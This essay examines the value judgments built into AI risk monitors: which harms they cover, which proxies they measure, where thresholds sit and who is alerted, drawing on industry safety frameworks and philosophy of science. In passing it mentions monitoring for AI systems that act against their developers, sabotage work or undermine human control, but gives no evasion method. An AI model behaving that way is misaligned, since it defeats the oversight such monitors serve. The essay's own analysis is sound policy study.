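# Value judgments in the design of AI risk-monitoring systems

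## The four choices in designing a risk monitor

A risk monitor, such as a smoke detector or an early-warning system for larger dangers, gathers signs of possible harm and warns someone when those signs reach a set level. Its designers must make four choices: which kinds of harm to cover (the domains), which measured quantities will represent each risk (the variables), what value counts as dangerous (the threshold), and who is alerted and how soon (the alert criterion). Engineers and statisticians make many of these choices, which can look like ordinary technical settings. Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence alone can settle such choices or whether they also require judgments about what matters and how much.

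A risk monitor can track AI or use AI as a tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two monitors of AI from work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a dangerous-capability test, researchers write tasks that stand in for steps towards a serious misuse, run an AI model on them, and compare its score with a level they set beforehand. A scanner of user conversations monitors how people use the model. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to give each exchange a probability of harm.

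AI systems can also be used to monitor risks in the world. A hospital alarm may use a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to warn nurses that sepsis is likely, and a financial-crisis model may use credit growth and house prices to warn a central bank. Designers can tune these systems against past cases, which are plentiful for sepsis but scarce for banking crises. People who monitor AI for catastrophe mostly lack such a record, because the disasters they fear have not happened. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make those harms possible.

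### An early-warning test at Google DeepMind

One working answer to that dilemma is an alarm that goes off before the danger arrives. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company tests its most capable models and what it does with the results. The current edition, version 3.1 of April 17, 2026, is the fourth since May 2024. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late September that it was still the newest one the company listed.

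The framework turns on "critical capability levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm, along some foreseeable path, if nobody added safeguards. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks, for example, when it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the ways it can happen.)

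Developers test at intervals, so a model could cross the critical level between two tests, and a test that raised an alert only at that level would do so too late. When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) therefore promised to test often enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 has an "alert threshold" for this purpose, which the company sets slightly below each critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a public summary of one model's features and test results, explains the reasoning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. It calls the gap between the threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer".

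Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and that models gain at most 15 points from one round of testing to the next. The alert then has to fire at 65 or below. This works only if progress is fairly smooth. Shah and colleagues say they rely on this assumption, and they expect no large jumps in general ability while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The 15-point limit must also hold. If models have usually gained ten points and once gained 15, the designer has to decide how unlikely a larger gain must be before the buffer is wide enough, and the record of past gains can't settle that decision.

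In February 2026, under the previous edition of the framework, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as the model before it had. It stayed below the alert threshold in the other four domains of that edition. Staff ran additional tests and concluded that the model fell short of the critical level for cyberattacks. The alert worked as an early warning because it prompted a closer look. But the case does not establish that the alert threshold and critical level were set correctly, because the company set both and judged the results.

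Responding to an alert also takes a good deal of judgment. Under version 3.1, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. If they find the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. The standard for warning outsiders is much higher. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments once it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

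### An imaginary monitoring office

Suppose a government sets up a small national office to monitor AI risk. Two of its designers, Rivera and Holt, are competent and honest, have read the same reports, and agree about every fact in them. The office and all its figures are invented, but each of its decisions has a counterpart in real monitors.

Rivera and Holt must first choose which domain to monitor. The office can cover either AI-aided attacks on hospital computers or AI-aided biological attacks, but not both. Both designers accept that the hospital attacks will cause about 100 deaths a year through delayed treatment, and that each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, so the expected harm is the same. Rivera would still watch for the biological attack, because she thinks a state's first duty is to prevent catastrophes. Holt thinks the office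 owes its protection first to the patients already dying because of the hospital attacks.

Shah and colleagues made a choice of this kind, which philosophers would call a representational decision, when they confined their plan to misuse by people and to AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. They left out honest mistakes by AI systems, mainly on the factual ground that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them less likely. They also left out "structural risks", harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, partly because a developer is badly placed to deal with them. A national office might be better placed, and could include structural risks on its list even if it accepted everything Shah and colleagues say about the risks.

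Say that Holt prevails and the office watches for attacks on hospitals. It now needs a variable for rating the several thousand reports of suspicious activity it receives each year. Holt proposes the money an attack would cost, and Rivera proposes the hours of care patients would lose. Either figure can be accurate, but a brief breach at a rich private hospital may top the list by cost while the closure of a rural clinic tops it by hours, and the office will send its investigators to whichever ranks first. The same question arises in tests of AI models. In its tests for manipulation, Google DeepMind reported that the odds of a changed belief were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. Someone who worries about how people vote or spend would also want to know what the participants did afterwards, and Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation mentions both beliefs and behaviour.

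The office settles on hours of care as its measure, converts them into a score from 0 to 100, and tests the score for a year in which ten of the reports turn out to be real attacks. A threshold of 40 would have caught nine of the ten and flagged 200 harmless reports as well. A threshold of 70 would have caught six and flagged 20 harmless ones. The lower threshold therefore avoids three misses (dangerous cases that the monitor fails to flag) but adds 180 false alarms. The designers agree that each false alarm takes up a day's work for two hospital technicians, and they agree on what each missed attack does to patients. Rivera thinks avoiding the three misses justifies the extra false alarms, and Holt disagrees. More data would make the four figures more accurate, but the designers would still have to judge how many lost working days one averted attack is worth. Philosophers discuss this trade-off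 as a problem of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Suppose Rivera and Holt compromise on 70. In a year like the trial year, the office will then have 26 flagged reports, 20 of them harmless, and it needs an alert criterion. Two weeks of checking would clear most of the 20, but a real attack would keep spreading in the meantime. Rivera wants to send every flag to every hospital the same day, with the name of the AI product involved. Holt wants to tell only the affected hospital and the product's developer until the checks are done, since most of the companies named immediately would have done nothing wrong. Both know the odds, but they disagree about how much harm to a wrongly accused company is acceptable for a faster warning.

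### What it means to embed a value

Elliott and Richards write in *An Introduction to Values and Science* that values reflect our ideals, preferences or goals. Philosophers call a value epistemic if it serves the search for truth, as accuracy does. Moral, political and practical values are non-epistemic, and all of Rivera and Holt's disagreements are about these. Elliott and Richards also describe a "borderlands" of values that are hard to classify as either, and note that people may need non-epistemic values to decide how much weight to give each epistemic one.

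The distinction matters because the value-free ideal builds on it. This doctrine holds that non-epistemic values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin argued in 1982 that epistemic values may guide scientific reasoning because they give evidence that a theory is true, and that other values give none. Heather Douglas, a leading critic of the ideal, describes it as keeping the core judgments of science "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

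Even defenders of the value-free ideal let moral and political values guide the choice of research topics and the use of results in policy. They could therefore grant that the office's domain and its alert criterion depend on such values, much as a cancer researcher's choice of subject does. The harder cases are the two choices in between, namely whether hours of lost care are the right measure of the risk and whether a report that scores 55 is dangerous. The easier choices also affect the harder ones. An office that never collects data on biological attacks will have little with which to judge them later, and Elliott and Richards report that, for reasons like this, philosophers increasingly doubt the boundary between choices that values may guide and choices they may not. They also report that most of the field now rejects the ideal, though some philosophers still defend a version of it,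 in part because they want science to remain a source that everyone can trust.

People can mean different things when they call a choice "value-laden". One critic of Rivera's preferred threshold of 40 may mean only that it has morally important effects, since patients' lives may depend on it. The thickness of a bridge cable is value-laden in this sense too. Another may mean that values motivated Rivera, who perhaps lost a relative in such an attack. This is a claim about her history, and it doesn't settle whether the number is a good one. A more demanding claim is that nobody could justify the number without appealing to values, because even with excellent trial data, an argument for 40 needs a premise about how bad a missed attack is compared with a wasted day. Finally, a critic who calls the threshold biased is alleging a fault, namely that it consistently pushes results away from the truth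 or from standards the office itself professes. This would happen if Rivera quietly used 40 for foreign products and 70 for domestic ones.

Elliott and Richards summarise a similar list that the philosopher Zina Ward published in 2021. Her list also includes effects, motives and justifications, but it has causal influence instead of bias. The two are worth distinguishing because a value can influence a designer who never thinks about it, and that influence may do no damage or even improve the result.

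The claim that a monitor embeds values is about how its design is justified. It doesn't accuse anyone of bad motives. An office could be free of bias, and in that sense neutral, while its threshold still depended on a moral premise. This is also why Rivera and Holt have to agree on the facts. If two people share all the evidence, make no mistakes in reasoning and still disagree, their disagreement comes from something other than evidence.

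A value judgment need not be moral or political. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that reasonable scientists can weigh accuracy and simplicity differently, and that difference could explain a dispute between a simple score and a slightly more accurate but complicated one. A value is contestable if informed and reasonable people can differ on it, and some moral values are not contestable. Deciding to monitor for mass poisoning relies on a value that almost everyone shares, since hardly anyone thinks mass poisoning is harmless, but deciding to put it ahead of attacks on hospitals relies on a contestable one.

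### When a value is hidden

An embedded value can be stated openly. Holt could write on the first page of the office's manual that it treats one missed attack as 30 times worse than a false alarm, and give his reasons. The value is hidden if he knows it and leaves it out. It is hidden more deeply if nobody has noticed it, which can happen when a programmer keeps the software's default cut-off and later staff inherit it. Technical language can also hide it, as when the manual calls 70 "the optimal threshold" and explains at length how the office validated the score without saying what the threshold is optimal for. Publication fixes the first problem. It does little for the second, because people cannot disclose a judgment they do not know they made. It may worsen the third, because readers who see so much technical detail will assume there is nothing left to dispute.

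Companies' safety frameworks state some value judgments and leave others unstated. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says that it balances safety with innovation. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, for example, it argues that the benefits of stricter security probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation. Because the company has published this judgment, readers can dispute it. But it defines its critical levels by "severe" harm and its lower tier of "tracked" levels by "significant but not severe" harm, without giving a figure for either.

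*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept in terms of probability and severity. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The reviewers acknowledge that the grades involve judgment, and the grades cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The case for stating a risk tolerance does not depend on the grades. A company that states no tolerance still sets one in effect by choosing its safeguards. If it then moves an alert threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it has corrected a measurement or decided to accept more risk.

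## Which domains a monitor covers

A risk tolerance covers only the harms that a developer has decided to track. Google DeepMind could set its alert thresholds with great care and still get no warning of a harm it had not chosen to track. Hardly anyone denies that this choice takes judgment, but people disagree about whether the judgment rests on contestable values and whether it affects later beliefs about the danger.

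### Representational decisions

Choosing which domains a monitor covers is what Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, call a representational decision. The term covers any choice about what a scientific model, trial or other representation includes or how it depicts those things.

Their main example is the comparator in a clinical trial, the treatment against which researchers test a new one. If researchers compare adalimumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with an older drug, methotrexate, they will learn how well those two work relative to each other but nothing about a third drug, sulfasalazine. The choice of methotrexate is adequate or inadequate for a purpose, rather than true or false, and people's purposes differ. A manufacturer may be content to show that its drug works better than a placebo. A doctor wants to know whether the drug is better than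 the one she already prescribes, and she can't learn that from a placebo trial, however well the researchers run it. Someone therefore has to decide whose questions the researchers should design the trial to answer, and that decision depends on values.

Even a number that looks like a plain fact can be a decision of this kind. Harvard and Winsberg point out that climate modellers might make gravity vary from the equator to the poles to compensate for a centrifugal effect they left out of the model. The modellers would choose those values because they make the model useful.

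Representational risk is the risk of making a representational decision that is inadequate for one's own purpose or someone else's. Harvard and Winsberg separate it from inductive risk, which they define narrowly as the risk of endorsing a false claim about the world. A poor representational decision can lead to a false claim, as in a trial they cite whose researchers combined several outcomes into one score and drew a false conclusion about a drug's effects. But a trial can also do harm when every statement in its results is true, because the results may be incomplete or may distract from what patients need to know. Harvard and Winsberg mention critics who accuse drug companies of keeping trials short, recording only some side effects and excluding patients with other illnesses, all of which help make a new drug's dangers harder to see.

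The same distinction applies to Rivera and Holt's office, which watches for attacks on hospitals. If the office flags a harmless report, it makes an inductive error. If somebody uses AI to make a pathogen, the office makes no such error, because it made no claim about pathogens. Its annual count of misses will not include the attack, so it could honestly report an excellent error record in a year when it gave no warning of a disaster.

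### From a short list to a value judgment

The argument that a list of domains embeds contestable values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More risks exist than any monitor can track.
2. Designers therefore have to select, and their criteria for selecting rank some harms above others.
3. Evidence about the harms does not settle that ranking.
4. So the list embeds value judgments, and some of them are contestable.

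*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier review of 74 frameworks. That review found 1,725 documented risks and sorted most of them into 24 kinds. No AI developer's framework comes close to covering all 24.

Saeri and colleagues also tried to rank the 24 risks. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise. Each of the 272 experts could name three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by only 26.8% of them, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The severity ratings were even closer together, with the top five risks all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so those averages would be little help to a designer who had to choose three domains.

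The severity scale is better evidence of value judgments than disagreement among experts, who may differ about facts, such as how soon a model could help someone build a weapon. To compare different kinds of harm, Saeri and colleagues had to treat some as equal. They gave the same top rating to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and damage such as a global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. They could not decide where to put it just by collecting more data about AI. The scale also had no place for harm to animals or AI systems. The experts who tried to rate risks to AI welfare found them so hard to fit in that Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

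Expected harm does not settle the ranking on its own. Saeri and colleagues note that the ISO 31000 standard for risk management advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm, but someone must first express deaths, money and lost freedoms in one unit. And Rivera and Holt disagreed even though their two kinds of attack had the same expected harm.

### Whether choosing a topic is harmless

Defenders of the value-free ideal can easily accept this whole argument, because choosing which domains to monitor looks like choosing research topics, and they already accept that values can influence that choice.

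Winsberg answered this in a 2018 book with an example that he and Harvard repeat. It is 1925, scientists generally think it unlikely that smoking causes cancer, and society must decide whether to pay for a study. The scientists can't predict whether the study will raise or lower the probability they give to the hypothesis, but they can predict that it will very likely change it. People decide whether to fund the study partly on the basis of what they care about, and their decision will therefore affect what a reasonable person believes about smoking ten years later.

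Harvard and Winsberg think this is reason enough to give up the distinction between an outer phase of science, where values are welcome, and an inner phase, where they are suspect. The example shows that values causally influence belief, but this doesn't quite justify giving up the distinction. A defender of the ideal can answer that once the evidence has been collected, it alone should determine the probability, whatever people's reasons for collecting it.

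For a monitor, though, even the causal influence is serious. If nobody funds the smoking study, the estimated probability of harm stays low because nobody has looked, and a smoker who takes comfort from the low figure has misread it. People consult a risk monitor to learn whether they are in danger, so they are especially likely to take the absence of a warning as good news, even if the list of domains is described as only a choice of topics.

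### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a domain only if it creates a risk that meets all five of the company's published criteria. The April 15 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

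The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from AI to severe harm. This requirement excludes idle speculation, but it also tends to exclude harms that nobody has thought of yet and harms with no clear causal path, such as a gradual loss of trust in anything people read.

It must be *measurable*, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of an ability that closely tracks the potential for harm. The company runs these tests on the model itself, usually before release, which makes it hard to include harms that depend on how millions of people later use the product. The requirement also tends to exclude harms that only people with security clearance can study. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "research categories" partly because much of the knowledge involved is classified, although it also cited physical obstacles such as obtaining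 fissile material.

The risk must be *severe*, which OpenAI defines by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage on a very large scale. Discrimination, loss of privacy and a corrupted election do not obviously fit that definition.

OpenAI requires the harm to be *net new*, meaning that people could not have brought it about with the tools available in about 2021. Fraud, propaganda and discrimination all existed then, but OpenAI counts a familiar harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. Whether these harms count as new therefore depends largely on how big a change the company requires.

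Lastly, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could put it right. Unemployment and dependence on chatbots build up over years, and governments can in principle respond to both. But a designer who doubts that governments will respond in time might call them irremediable.

These are sensible criteria for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a test before release is most useful against harms that follow quickly from what the model can do. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The list would be inadequate for a different purpose, such as finding out which harms AI is likely to do by 2030. The experts in the Delphi study gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by then, and environmental harm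 a 12% chance, even if companies and governments took practical and cost-effective precautions. These estimates are only averages of personal judgments, but the same experts also gave a 12% chance to weapons and cyberattacks, which OpenAI does track.

### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked categories, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, promising "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

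OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria, which it tied to its definition of severe harm. It believed many of these risks called for society-wide solutions. It also said it was already addressing them by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating attempts to use them for covert influence, and supporting state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-made content.

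Critics objected within days. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded a group to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, argued that persuasion might be gravely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Her complaint is about whose harm counts, since a definition of severity that adds up deaths and dollars across a whole population gives little weight to a harm that kills nobody but falls heavily on a few groups.

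Faster AI research injures no one directly, but OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because rapid progress could outrun the company's ability to notice new dangers and keep control, which could lead to severe harm. Mass manipulation might also lead to severe harm indirectly, for instance by weakening the elections that restrain a government. There may be good reasons to think one of these routes is more likely or worse than the other, but OpenAI did not compare them when it removed persuasion from the domains it tracks.

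OpenAI's best defence is that it handles the risk elsewhere. This argument has some merit, because whether a list is adequate depends on what else is in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes the argument more carefully. It suggests that watching how people use a model after release is the best way to deal with covert influence campaigns, and that testing the model beforehand is less suitable. That is reasonable, because a laboratory test of how well a model argues can't show how a campaign will spread.

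But handling a risk elsewhere may mean handling it less strictly. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "high" level in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It could give that warning so quickly because it had already defined a critical level for cyber abilities and tested for it. It had no critical level for persuasion, so it could not have given a similar warning about a model's power to manipulate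 people.

The governance framework puts manipulation back on a list. It covers four domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation is the only one without a graded series of risk levels, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". The company now has two lists in force at once. Its models and its knowledge of them are the same for both, but it uses one list to set out its own priorities and the other to show regulators that it is following their rules. Harvard and Winsberg's account would lead one to expect the lists to differ with their purpose.

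Whether a good test of persuasion exists is roughly a factual question, but whether a company should track only what it can test is a separate question. There is a good reason for such a rule, because a threshold that nobody can measure may reassure people without protecting them. But the rule could also mean ignoring a grave risk until the tests are good, and two people who agree about how good the tests are can weigh these dangers differently. They can also disagree about how closely a test must track the harm. Google DeepMind uses its manipulation tests, which measured changes in belief, even though they are imperfect.

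Measurability also depends on what people have paid to measure, as with smoking in 1925. A domain that a company leaves off its list may attract less research funding and so continue to fail the test of measurability. OpenAI's research categories partly remedy this, since the company promises to invest in better tests for them. It did not include persuasion among them, although it said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities.

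### Other developers and public bodies

Developers of similar models choose only partly similar lists of domains to monitor, which suggests that the evidence does not settle which domains a monitor should cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds that call for stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic training make known kinds, and replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. Another concerns AI systems that people rely on for high-stakes work and that could sabotage it. The last concerns automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important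 and addresses them through its rules for users and its research on social effects. For the automated research threshold, it tests only AI research for now, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others where automation might be dangerous.

Google DeepMind's list is broader. The edition in force in February 2026 covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; and AI systems that might undermine human control. Version 3.1 still has a critical level for manipulation.

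The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names the same four domains as OpenAI's governance framework. It also asks developers to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A public body that has to protect rights has more reason to ask for this than a company deciding on a release date.

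All these lists include biological weapons, but they differ on manipulation, and Anthropic's differs from the others on cyberattacks. Some of these differences may come from factual beliefs about what models can do, or from legal requirements, rather than from differing values. None of the three companies has a separate threshold for the centralization of power, the second most common top concern in the Delphi study, although Anthropic mentions disruptions to the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research. Each organisation may believe that someone else is dealing with the problem, and nobody is responsible for checking.

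Agreement between lists is weak evidence too, because their designers borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with influencing its five criteria. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, mainly on the EU code. Borrowing saves work, but it can pass on choices that suited someone else's purpose. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who made up a set of modelling assumptions with a colleague in a week to meet a deadline. The economist later saw people in a distant country still using them, and did not know whether they were the right assumptions.

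The British government openly changed its priorities in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The reasons it gave do not depend on biased AI systems having become rarer or less harmful. The government can fairly say that Britain has separate regulators for equality and data protection, but those regulators do not have the institute's specialist staff or its early access to new models. A person who had lost a job because of a biased hiring system could accept every fact in the announcement and still want the institute to investigate such systems.

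### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

Many of these lists favour catastrophes, and critics have long complained that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published the next year, quotes the editorial as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the complaint is right, adding a catastrophic domain to a monitor draws attention away from all its other domains.

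Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years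 and how great their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The rise in the third was smaller and not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

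One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, with 3,000 participants, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11, well within the range of chance. A small distraction effect remains possible, but the larger experiment does not support it.

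*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi found something close to this for public concern in the minutes after people read a headline. On the main measures in their experiments, participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, but a monitoring office with ten investigators can't assign all ten to biological weapons and all ten to hospitals. The experiments did not test whether an institution shifts money, staff or testing time from one domain to another when it adds a catastrophe to its list.

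Some looser evidence comes from politics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. It gives the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who has acted on present-day problems with AI while critically assessing proposals about future ones. This counts against a simple trade-off in attention, but a larger share of new funding could still go to one kind of harm even if attention to both grew.

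In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings concern which messages move people, and they do not show that extinction warnings reduce concern about jobs.

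The debate divides harms into catastrophic and immediate ones, which is itself a choice about how to represent them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither category properly captures what AI may do to people in poorer countries, and points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before today's language models. A national office could split its budget evenly between the two categories and still assign no one to monitor harms that its country's AI products cause abroad.

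## Which variables stand for a risk

After designers choose which domains a monitor covers, they have to decide what to measure in each. They can't measure the danger of a cyberattack directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Rivera and Holt's office used hours of lost care as its proxy for the harm an attack does to patients. Some proxies fail to track the risk, and evidence can show this. The choice is harder when two proxies are both accurate but rank the same cases in opposite orders.

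### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Suppose a safety inspector has time to visit only one of two coal mines. The figures are invented, and each is a yearly average over a long period.

| | Old mine | Modern mine |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 1,000 | 400 |
| Coal produced (tons) | 1 million | 2 million |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per million tons | 2 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 2 | 2.5 |

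If a government needs two million tons of coal a year, four miners would die producing it at mines like the old one, and one would die at the modern mine. But an individual miner is safer working at the old mine. The death rates per ton and per miner are both correct, and the inspector would visit a different mine depending on which she used.

Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson noticed the same pattern in American coal mining in their 1982 book, *Risk/Benefit Analysis*. As Slovic (1997) retells it in *The Risk Game*, mines became much less risky between 1950 and 1970 by deaths per ton and marginally riskier by deaths per employee. Official figures support this. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected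 Years, 1949-2011* gives the output for those years as 560 million and 613 million tons. Deaths per million tons fell from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.80. Single years vary a good deal (the rate per thousand miners was already 1.78 in 1951), so the second comparison supports little more than "marginally riskier".

Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner. Output per miner rose more than threefold over those 20 years, enough to outweigh the fall in deaths per ton, so deaths per miner rose. Fischhoff gives the same explanation in *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies for the US National Research Council, and quotes Crouch and Wilson on which measure to use. They thought deaths per ton was the better measure for a nation that has to get a certain amount of coal, while deaths per worker was perhaps more relevant for a labour leader.

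Labour writers had made the complaint long before. In *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in the magazine *Labor Age*, Silverman (1927) accused statisticians of counting deaths per ton "to cover up the wholesale slaughter in American mines". She may have been wrong about their motives, but her objection to the measure doesn't depend on them. A mine owner can lower the number of deaths per ton by buying machines that raise output, even if the work stays as deadly as before.

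Slovic extends the point to measures that look even simpler. Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to the death of a young person, who had more years to lose. A count of deaths gives equal weight to the young and the old, and to sudden deaths and those that follow years of painful illness. Slovic argues that this equal weighting is also a value judgment.

A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that the two death rates answer different questions, and that each answer is a fact. This is right, so the value judgment lies in the choice of question. A statistician can avoid choosing by publishing both rates, but the inspector has to choose because she can make only one visit. The designers of a monitor that ranks cases or triggers an alert are in the same position as the inspector. They could combine the two rates into one score, but then they would have to decide how much to weight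 each.

### Output, jobs and poverty

Economists have argued over proxies for decades, with better data than anyone has about AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year, and governments often treat it as a proxy for how well people live. It leaves out unpaid care and housework, does not subtract the loss of a felled forest, and does not show how income is distributed. Simon Kuznets, who drew up early national accounts for the United States, warned in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its income. GDP may still be an excellent measure of production, but a government that tracked only GDP would get no warning of a decline in welfare that did not reduce production.

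The members of the United Nations asked for alternatives to GDP in their 2024 Pact for the Future. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed an expert group, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend measures. A longer list of measures would make more kinds of decline visible, but governments would have to decide what to do when some measures improve and others get worse.

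Unemployment statistics raise a similar problem. In the headline US rate, people count as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for work in the past four weeks. The broadest official rate adds people who want a job and have looked within the past year but not the past four weeks, and people who work part time because they can't get full-time work. In late 2009 the headline rate was about 10% and the broad one about 17%. The two usually rise and fall together, but the choice between them can affect who gets aid. Suppose one town's factory puts all its workers on half time, while an identical factory in another town lays off half of its workers. Both towns lose the same hours and wages, but the headline rate rises only in the second, so an official who sends aid wherever that rate rises will send none to the first.

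In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. This raised its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. According to the bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into adjusted dollars, found the median, which was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, and rounded it to the nearest ten cents.

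The count of people in poverty was higher because the poverty line rose, not because people had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) points out that the new data put the income of people at the top of the world's poorest tenth 16% higher than the old data did, after inflation. If the line had only kept up with inflation, it would have risen to $2.38, and the count for 2024 would have been about 540 million rather than the 817 million counted with the $3.00 line.

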